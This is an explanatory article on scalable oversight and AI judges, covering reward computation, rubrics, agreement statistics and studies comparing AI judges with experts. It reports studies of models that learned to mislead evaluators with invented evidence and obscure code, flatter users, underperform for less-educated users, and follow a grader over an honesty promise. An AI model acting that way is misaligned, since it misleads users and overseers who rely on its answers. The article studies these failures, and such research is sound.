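# Scalable oversight and whether AI judges can match brilliant human experts

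## What are scalable oversight and AI judges?

Scalable oversight refers to methods that aim to judge AI work correctly when the judge is less capable than the AI. The judge may be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model that scores another model's answers or chooses between them. Developers use AI judges to test and train models. During training, a model can pick up bad habits from the judge's mistakes.

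### From an answer to a changed model

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make it more likely to write the kind of answer that earned a high reward.

Suppose someone asks whether a headache needs a doctor. Under a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes several answers to the question, and the judge scores each one. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) had the model write eight answers per question and used a version of the algorithm that subtracts the group's average from each score. If the average is 0.6, an answer that scored 0.9 counts as +0.3, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers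 that determine what it writes) to make that answer more likely. An answer that scored 0.2 counts as −0.4 and becomes less likely. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran 100 rounds of this, with 32 questions in each.

The model receives only the judge's score, so if the judge prefers a soothing answer to a correct one, the algorithm makes the soothing answer more likely. If all eight answers get the same score, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

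An AI judge often works from a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training models to write research reports, the judge receives the question, the answer and a single criterion, and returns a whole number from 0 to 4, which the program divides by 4. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a scheme in which each criterion has a weight and the judge marks it true or false. The reward is the total weight of the criteria marked true, divided by the total of the positive weights. For the headache question, a rubric might give 5 for asking about warning signs, 3 for explaining when to seek urgent care, 2 for plain wording, and −4 for a wrong painkiller dose. An answer that asks about warning signs in plain words but gets the dose wrong earns (5 + 2 − 4) / 10, or 0.3.

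The rubric narrows what the judge has to decide, but the judge still has to detect that the dose is wrong, so the choice of judge matters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed, varied the judge, and found a meaningful difference in the trained models.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and pick the better one. Reading every answer a model writes during training would take far too many people, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer people would prefer and scores the answers accordingly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) calls the procedure very effective when human evaluators can tell whether a model's behaviour is good or bad. Anthropic still collects human preferences, and its July 2026 system card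 for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve its models.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with an AI judge. An early form was Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic in which a model judges answers against written principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes such principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgment. The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and dropped the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to verify, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model that writes the answers also grades them using rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it to do both with only a small set of human annotations. Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, two models from another Chinese company, also learned from AI judges that compare answers in pairs. Agnihotri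 and Kapoor, who reviewed the reports on all three models, point out that none includes information on whether the judge's scores are calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

A verifiable reward needs no rater or judge, because a program checks the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas where this works: mathematics with a known result, code that must pass tests, formal logic, facts that can be checked against a database, and games that end in a win or loss. The check takes few resources and is consistent, but it can fail when it is less strict than the task requires. For example, code may pass a limited set of tests without doing what the user needed.

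Most of what people ask of an AI has no such check. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) gives creative writing and summarization as examples, and medical advice, policy analysis and experimental design are others. In mathematics, a program can confirm a final number or a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but it cannot directly check a proof written in ordinary prose.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured how much accuracy a model loses when an AI judge replaces the answer key in training. They used competition mathematics, where either can supply the reward. They trained a small model of 1.7 billion parameters, or weights, several times, changing only the reward. With the answer key as the reward, its accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.9%. With an AI judge that never saw the key, it rose to 76.8%. Random rewards added less than a point, so most of the gain came from the judge's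 scores. When they trained the model only on problems it had mostly failed before, the judge led to slightly lower accuracy than the key (74.1% against 75.3%, a gap small enough to be noise). The judge also became overconfident, giving answers an average 28% chance of being right when 17% were.

That is a good result for AI judges, but the judge had 26 billion parameters, about fifteen times as many as the model it was scoring. The researchers had also tuned its scores on about a thousand answers whose correctness they knew. Scalable oversight is about the opposite case, in which the judge is weaker than the model it scores.

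### The oversight problem

The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists it as one of five research problems. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot's reward would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every round of training, so the designer relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can satisfy that one by hiding the mess under a rug. In this version of the problem, the user would judge the work correctly but lacks the time to inspect it.

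Later work took up a harder version of the problem, in which the overseer lacks the ability to judge the work and more time may not help. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Its human supervisors could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

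In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) argues that the problem arises in "fuzzy tasks", such as giving health advice, where no simple automatic signal is good enough and the model may be able to do better than its raters can recognise. Superior ability alone does not create the problem. The Go program AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, but its developers did not need those players' opinions because the program learned from whether it won or lost each game.

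Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't remove this difficulty, because someone still has to ask whether the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one. When a model grades its own work, as DeepSeek's does, the judge cannot be more capable than the model. Such a judge may still work, because checking is sometimes easier than doing. A sudoku solution, for example, is easier to check than to find. Burns and colleagues note that scalable oversight methods typically rely on this difference or on breaking a problem into parts. It is much less obvious that a specialist's medical opinion is easier to check than to write.

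Researchers have proposed several remedies, including debate, in which two AIs argue against each other before a judge. These remain research methods. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) stated that there was no known documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. But companies already use AI judges to train their models, as the DeepSeek report shows.

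### Testing a judge against answers it cannot see

Measuring how often a judge is right requires knowing the right answers, and nobody may know them for questions beyond every human expert. Experimenters get around this by using a judge who knows less than the model, rather than harder questions. They take questions with known answers (the ground truth), hide the answers from the judge, and count how often the judge picks correctly.

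Researchers can make a judge weak in many ways. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes experiments that use short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Someone who has read the story stands in for the expert, and the judge, who has not read it, stands in for the non-expert. Each question has two possible answers, so a judge who guesses will be right half the time, and accuracy reliably above 50% is a gain. Bowman and colleagues gave their participants five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. In other experiments, a small language model judges the answers of a larger one.

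Cotra proposed a more demanding design called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then use the model to try to match the experts, who give no help and only score the result at the end.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by scoring participants against an existing answer key, with no experts present. This makes an experiment far cheaper to run, but researchers can tell only how many answers were right, not how well a careful expert could have done with the same model.

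Raw accuracy is hard to compare across tasks, since 75% may be excellent on one and poor on another. Burns and colleagues introduced a measure that adjusts for this, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (method − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

In their experiments, the weak baseline is the accuracy of a small model that acts as the teacher, and the ceiling is the accuracy of a large model trained on the correct answers. The method is whatever the researchers are testing, such as training the large model on the small model's answers, including its errors. Suppose the baseline is 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the method reaches 75%. The method has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is 50%. PGR is 0 if the method only matches the baseline and negative if it does worse.

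PGR can make a small improvement look large. With a baseline of 88% and a ceiling of 90%, an improvement of one percentage point gives a PGR of 50%, and a difference that small may be due to chance. PGR also depends on what the researchers chose as the ceiling, so it is easier to interpret alongside the accuracies used to calculate it.

### Knowing, saying and recognising

Researchers use different tests for whether a model has the information needed to answer a question, whether its answer uses that information, and whether the judge can recognise a correct answer. People often treat all of these problems as one failure. For example, they may not distinguish between a model giving a poor answer about a rare drug interaction and a judge giving a good answer a low score.

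Researchers need a measurable definition of what a model "knows". Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as a little extra training on good examples, would make it perform well. Burns and colleagues use a similar idea to set the ceiling in the PGR formula. They train the large model on correct answers and treat its score as roughly everything it knows about the task. Neither test is perfect, since extra training may teach a model something new as well as bring out what it had already learned.

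A model can know an answer in this sense and still not give it. Cotra's example is GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. It had absorbed a vast amount of text about illnesses and remedies, perhaps enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to respond to health questions as a random internet user might. To detect such a gap, researchers compare the model's ordinary answers with what it can do after the extra training. Burns and colleagues also distinguish honesty, which is reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, which is reporting what is true. A model with a false belief can be honest without being truthful.

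Researchers measure how well a judge recognises good answers by showing it right and wrong answers and counting its mistakes. A model may have learned about a drug interaction and describe it correctly, but the judge may still score a more familiar answer higher even though it leaves the interaction out. This mistake loses the model a point in a test, while in training the low score makes the model less likely to give the correct answer next time, even if it retains the knowledge.

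## Why might a capable model give the average person's answer instead of the expert's?

If judges keep marking down correct answers, a model can end up with an expert's knowledge and a layperson's answers. The argument that this will happen has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model has the information it needs to give the expert's answer.
2. On some questions, most people believe something that experts know to be false.
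3. Training makes a model more likely to produce what people write, or what people approve of.
4. Therefore, on those questions, the model gives the popular answer even though it could give the expert's.

In her 2021 essay, Cotra asks how the people training a model could get its best health advice, and know they had got it, when they understand less about illness than the model does. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in November 2024 that people who ask an AI something are really asking "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Data labelers are the people AI companies pay to write and rate example answers. In his example, reported in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means*, someone who wants an AI's view on how to run a government might as well pay "Mary from Ohio" $10 for half an hour's work.

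### Imitating what people write

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by matching the patterns in its data. Suppose 70 of every 100 web pages about a remedy repeat a myth about it. A model that predicts those pages well will give the myth a probability of about 70%, whatever it has learned from medical journals. The prediction also depends on the preceding text, so the same model may continue a journal article correctly but continue a forum post with the myth. GPT-3's poor health advice in Cotra's example is an error of this kind.

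Whether a model has better advice to give than the average person depends on how it stores what it has read. It may represent what is true separately from what various kinds of people say. Or it may have learned only which statements tend to appear together, without distinguishing the true ones. In that case, the model has no better advice to bring out, and training would have to supply the truth from outside. Cotra thought GPT-3's responses to certain prompts were suggestive evidence of usable medical knowledge.

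A model trained to imitate people is not always limited to average performance. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes a mathematical model in which a computer learns only to predict people's answers but can still outperform them.

One reason is that averaging reduces random error. Suppose 100 people estimate a number, and each misses it by a random amount, typically about 20. Their average typically misses by only 2, because the high and low errors mostly cancel. Now suppose they all learned from the same faulty textbook, which pushes every answer up by 15. One person's typical error becomes 25 (the square root of 15² + 20²), and the error of the average is about 15.1. Adding more people would bring it closer to 15 but never below.

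Averaging people's answers doesn't remove a misconception, because many people share the same error. On a yes-or-no question, averaging can even reduce accuracy. If 70 out of 100 people are wrong, a person picked at random is right 30% of the time, while a model that always gives the most common answer is never right.

A model can also combine what different specialists know. Cunningham gives an example with two specialists, to which numbers have been added here. Three unknown quantities, a, b and c, determine the answer to every question. The first specialist has observed that a + b + c = 8 and that a − b + c = 4, so b must be 2. The second has observed that a + b + c = 8 and that a + b − c = 6, so c must be 1. Neither can work out a − b − c, but a model that learns from both sets of records can infer that a is 5 and that the answer is 2.

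This works because the specialists wrote down only what they had observed. Suppose they also write down guesses about everything else. The first knows that a and c add up to 6 and guesses 3 for each. The second knows that a and b add up to 7 and guesses 3.5 for each. Cunningham conjectures that a model trained on all their answers would learn the average of their beliefs, which is a = 3.25, b = 2.75 and c = 2. It would now answer 2.5 for a − b + c. The first specialist knew that the answer was 4, and that knowledge was in the data, but the model would average it with the second specialist's guesses.

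Cunningham concludes that language models work as well as they do because people tend to write about what they know. A model answers questions about insects like an entomologist because entomologists are the people likely to answer them. For the same reason, it answers questions about astrology like an astrologer. When asked about Virgos in 2023, GPT-4 listed their supposed traits. This problem is much narrower than sounding like the average person on everything. Cunningham expects poor answers on conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, where the people who say the most are sometimes the least accurate.

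### Rewarding what raters believe

After pretraining, developers reward a model for answers that people approve of. Suppose 70 of 100 raters hold a misconception, and each rater approves of answers that match their own belief. An answer that repeats the misconception gets an average reward of 0.70, and a correct answer gets 0.30. If the correct answer includes a good explanation that persuades 35 of the 70 raters, its reward rises only to 0.65, so training still makes the model more likely to repeat the misconception.

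If a share m of the raters hold a misconception, and explaining the correct answer converts a fraction c of them, the correct answer scores 1 − m + cm. This exceeds the mistaken answer's score of m only if c is greater than 2 − 1/m. The explanation therefore has to convert about 57% of the mistaken raters when 70% of all raters are mistaken, and about 89% when 90% are.

These figures assume that each rater sees only one answer. If raters see both, the 35 who find the explanation convincing will drop the misconception, and raters will prefer the correct answer by 65 to 35. RLHF usually relies on comparisons, so the correct answer has a better chance than in the first calculation. But a model can also learn to defend the misconception well, which may stop some of those 35 raters from changing their minds.

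People often evaluate answers on subjects they know less about than the model does. In *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), an automatic classifier rated the user as having less expertise than the model in 80.1% of 25,033 conversations with the assistant Copilot.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes what a model might learn from the people who label its training data. In its example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault, and a prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Under some plans, the diamond would be stolen, but a camera that had been tampered with would still show it in place. To forecast that footage correctly, the prediction model must in some sense have information about the tampering. The developers therefore train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases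 simple enough for people to label.

Two different kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A "direct translator" converts the prediction model's information into human terms. If the prediction model represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault or, say, in a robber's pack. A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from watching the footage. The two agree on simple cases, but if the diamond has been stolen and the footage looks fine, the translator reports the theft while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

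Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If people mislabel 30 of 1,000 training cases because the footage fooled them, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels and the translator only 970. With perfect labels the two would score the same, and Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious which one training would find. They were looking for any plausible way a training method could fail, not forecasting what real models do. They also thought it plausible, at first sight, that training would produce the translator.

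The human simulator imitates whoever labelled the data, so it doesn't necessarily give an average person's answer. If cardiologists supply the labels, its answer will be what a cardiologist would conclude.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval improves answers or only makes them look better. The study used two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

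The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a reward model trained either on people's judgments of similar arguments or on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check a program with a few simple tests.

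They then hired people to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers about passages. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program, and could run it and write their own tests. Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely changed.

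| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

An evaluator who guesses between two answers is wrong half the time, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. The evaluators had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

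The question-answering model had learned to invent more believable evidence, including statistics, and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models gave more correct answers than the approval-trained ones and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the approval-trained models could have learned to do better, but didn't because their reward was faulty. Their behavior is an example of reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well.

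The experiment is good evidence that evaluators' approval can rise without the answers becoming more correct. It is weaker evidence about popular misconceptions, because the evaluators had no prior beliefs about the passages and the model's arguments persuaded them. The evaluators also had relevant skills but little time, and the researchers did not compare evaluators of different ability. An expert with several hours might have caught many of the errors.

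### Do models adjust to who is asking or grading?

A model that has learned to tell people what they will accept might give less accurate answers to people who seem to know less. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested for this by putting short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all significantly less accurate for users with less education on TruthfulQA, a test that targets common misconceptions. GPT-4's decline on science exam questions was not statistically significant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters with little expertise may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and that the training data may be biased, but they did not test either explanation.

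*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) describes a similar comparison between "very educated" and "very uneducated" users that found no significant difference. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average. It also reports that whether the user claimed to be a beginner or advanced made little difference, at most 4.4% for any model.

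*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern when six models were asked for help with quitting smoking. Five of the six gave fewer facts to self-described experts than to novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave novices an average of 4.17 of seven core facts and experts 2.74. The models may have left out what a lung specialist would already know, so this is hardly evidence that novices get worse advice. The personas also differed in occupation and smoking history, and a program counted the facts by matching phrases.

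In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) examined why models defer to users. They gave four recent models questions along with a user's mistaken belief about the answer, and told them either that the user would see the reply or that only a private grader checking for factual accuracy would. The mistaken belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. If the models had been trying to please the user, hiding the reply should have reduced the shift. Claims from apparently reliable sources, such as an expert or a reference work, moved the models more than the user's own opinion did. Earlier training on approval could still have created the habit of deferring.

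Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, traced sycophancy through 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to release. Every pretrained model already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable person's. When the user objected to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept the answer, while every later version dropped it more often. Imitation in pretraining and later training therefore seem to cause different kinds of deference. The later stages include training on example conversations as well as on preferences, so training for approval may not be the whole cause of the second kind.

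*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that training can make a model follow its grader. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, then trained copies on invented documents about what the grader rewards. In one test, the model had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to be honest. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

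However, Højmark and colleagues varied the grader's preferences, not its knowledge. A model that follows its grader this closely might well give a poorly informed grader the popular answer, but testing this would require a separate experiment.

### Changing the raters, the data, the prompt or the reward

One remedy is to hire better raters. According to The Decoder, Karpathy notes that companies have physicians answer medical questions and leading mathematicians such as Terence Tao help with mathematics. The model needs only enough examples to learn how a professional would respond. If 10 of 100 cardiologists hold a misconception that 70 of 100 members of the public hold, the correct answer scores 0.90 with the cardiologists instead of 0.30 with the public. Karpathy adds that this does not guarantee expert answers, because the model may still lack the knowledge or the reasoning skill. Expert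 time is also expensive, and Wen and colleagues consider judgments from experts working without time limits too costly for large-scale training.

As Cunningham's model predicts, training on text written by experts reduces dilution by increasing the share of writing from people who know the subject. He warns that training on answers written by non-expert paid raters could have the opposite effect. Those answers improve a model's scores on most benchmarks but may make it less likely to use niche information that an expert would have.

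Training a model on people's approval can also produce better answers than training it to imitate them, because people can recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Cunningham cites an experiment in which a model learned to summarise text from people's evaluations, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. But raters are less likely to notice that an answer omits something they have never heard of, such as a drug interaction.

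Users can try asking for expert answers. The model's prediction depends on the text before it, so a question in a specialist's vocabulary tends to draw a specialist's reply. Cunningham imagines a model that has picked up a pattern in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed. It gives the astronomers' answer when someone asks where Venus will be on June 16, but it may give a better one when completing the sentence "On June 16 Venus was observed to be". He knew of no clear real example, and most users would not know which wording to choose.

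The smoking study shows that claiming expertise can also backfire. Yousefi and colleagues tried an instruction that listed the core medical facts every user should receive when relevant. It narrowed the differences between personas in all six models but did not increase the total number of facts in every model.

Verifiable rewards are the strongest reply, because a program that checks the answer gives the correct result a 1 and the popular mistake a 0, however many people believe it. On checkable problems, models have surpassed most experts. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI newsletter, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than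 any rater could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

### Judgments that nobody can check

The argument therefore fails as a claim about capable models in general. It holds up better for questions where no program can check the answer and the available raters cannot recognise the right one, such as whether a new economic policy will work or which of two research projects is more promising. On such questions, a model could combine evidence from many fields and reach a better judgment than any of its raters, but they would reward it for giving whichever answer they found more convincing.

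These questions may become rarer over time. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, said that AI companies keep extending their training data from verifiable tasks to less verifiable ones. He expects skill at the less verifiable tasks to lag, but not by years. He believes the companies also have models judge the results of these tasks. He said this can work for a while, but "eventually it breaks down".

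On the remaining questions, hiring experts changes whose mistakes the model learns. If 70 of 100 specialists share an error, a correct answer again earns 0.30, and the model gives their answer even if it could give a better one. An AI judge would help if it made different errors from the specialists. But if it learned from the same textbooks and raters, it may approve of the same mistake, and a vote among a hundred copies of it would not help.

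## How closely do AI judges agree with human experts, and where do they err?

Researchers test AI judges by giving them answers that human experts have also graded and comparing the verdicts. On everyday chat questions, AI judges now agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Their agreement with specialists varies much more across fields and studies. AI judges also make some systematic errors, such as favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

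### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is exact match, the share of answers on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. It can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose an expert calls 90 answers good and 10 bad. A judge that calls every answer good matches the expert on 90% of them but never catches a bad one.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

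kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each kept the same number of "good" and "bad" verdicts but assigned them at random. The judge in the example always says "good", so it would match the expert 90% of the time no matter which 90% of the answers the expert rated "good". Its kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 0.

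A judge that calls 85 of the 90 good answers good and catches 5 of the 10 bad ones also matches the expert on 90 answers, but it has some ability to tell good from bad. The judge and the expert each call 90 answers good, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect.

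Kappa can also mislead when nearly every answer gets the same grade, because it can be low even if the raters rarely disagree. For example, if two experts each call 98 of 100 answers good, and neither calls bad an answer that the other calls bad, they agree on 96 answers, but their kappa is slightly below zero.

Weighted kappa treats a 7 against an 8 as a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 9, while Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can handle three or more raters. Many studies instead report correlation, which measures only whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that consistently scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do. Its correlation with them could be 0.95 while its kappa was only 0.45. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, also measures agreement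 on pass or fail, because a judge can rank the answers in the right order and still fail many that a human grader would pass.

Experts disagree with each other too, so a judge's kappa is hard to interpret without the kappa between experts. Suppose two cardiologists each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A perfect judge would agree with each of them only 90% of the time. Agreement of 85% would therefore be good on these questions but poor in a field where experts agree 98% of the time.

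*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes the standard practice of calling an AI judge reliable if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. A judge that passes this test could replace one expert on the panel. However, it may still share the experts' mistakes, and where experts disagree, matching them may not be the right goal.

### Judging with and without the correct answer

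*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 AI judges from nine companies in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments on three existing sets of questions. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons between two chat answers, with verdicts from human experts. JudgeBench has 350 items in mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis, with labels based on which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

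The table shows six of the judges on the first two sets.

| Judge | MT-Bench, exact match | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, exact match | JudgeBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% | 0.309 |
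| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% | 0.392 | 65.6% | 0.271 |

On MT-Bench, all 21 AI judges matched the human verdict between 79% and 85% of the time. People agree with each other on 81–82% of these comparisons, according to figures quoted in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The judges have therefore reached the level of human agreement, and MT-Bench can no longer separate strong judges from weak ones.

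On JudgeBench, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was right only two-thirds of the time, when guessing would get half right. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was right more than 95% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Someone who picked a judge for its agreement with human preferences could end up with one that often fails to recognise a correct answer.

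The kappas on MT-Bench look low compared with the exact-match rates, and much of the gap may come from how the judges handled ties. Norman and colleagues' exact-match figures leave out comparisons that the human called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. They attribute the low kappas to chance agreement, which they estimate at about one-third because there are three possible verdicts (either answer is better, or they tie). But with that much chance agreement, an exact match of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement of only about 65%.

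Norman and colleagues also switched off the reasoning that seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, normally write before they answer. Those models might have done better with it.

Han and colleagues gave 54 AI judges a question, the correct answer and another model's answer, and asked how well the two answers matched. Three people marked each of the 1,994 answers in the same way, and the average kappa between two people was 0.801. Of the 54 judges, 27 met the researchers' standard for human-level marking, with kappas from 0.753 to 0.813. The human markers had at least a bachelor's degree and relevant expertise, so "human-level" means as good as a competent professional, not a leading specialist.

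Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa in that study but the lowest of all 21 judges on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B, second from the bottom on JudgeBench, also met the standard with a kappa of 0.786. Mixtral had written some of the answers it marked, which may have affected its score, but the contrast is more likely due to the study's easier task. A judge given the correct answer only has to compare two texts, whereas a judge without it has to work out which answer is right, which can be as hard as answering the question.

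Close agreement with human experts when marking against an answer key is weak evidence that an AI judge can do scalable oversight, where nobody can supply the key. This agreement is more relevant to rewards based on expert-written answers or rubrics, which experts can write only for questions they know how to answer.

### Medicine, law and research

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that compared AI judges with medical experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. These raw percentages include agreement by chance and depend on how each study defined agreement. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is easy when experts disagree. For example, if three experts split two to one on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches at least one of them.

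An overall agreement score can also hide which kinds of harmful reply a judge tends to miss. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Three AI judges checked the replies against seven criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion or failed to refer the person to professional help. Overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for a Gemini model, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On individual criteria, it ranged from 0.34 for Kimi to 1.00 for Gemini.

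In medicine, it also matters which way a judge errs, because approving a dangerous answer is usually worse than rejecting a safe one. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI judges with human raters on whether a model's responses were appropriate when important information was missing. On 50 responses, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. This is only modest evidence of a bias, because the other clinician was by definition more lenient too. Agreement among the human raters was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.79), so 50 responses are too few for a precise comparison.

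The closest match between an AI judge and experts comes from research writing. *DeepSurvey* (2026) presents a system that writes surveys of the scientific literature, and compares an AI judge with human experts at assessing the quality of such surveys. The average kappa was 0.646 between the judge and an expert, 0.696 between two experts, and almost exactly zero for random scores. Replacing one expert on the panel with the judge lowered the panel's Fleiss' kappa only from 0.658 to 0.640, so by the usual standard this judge could nearly stand in for an expert.

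Law examiners can disagree with each other more than AI judges do. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and three AI judges mark the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam on a scale of 0 to 10. The average weighted kappa was 0.47 between examiners and 0.71 between AI judges.

Three of the 15 answers account for most of the difference. They raised points the regulations didn't cover, so the examiners had to use their own judgment. On the other 12 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the AI judges. The AI judges were more consistent on the three contested answers, but that isn't evidence that their marks were better, because the regulations didn't settle what those marks should be.

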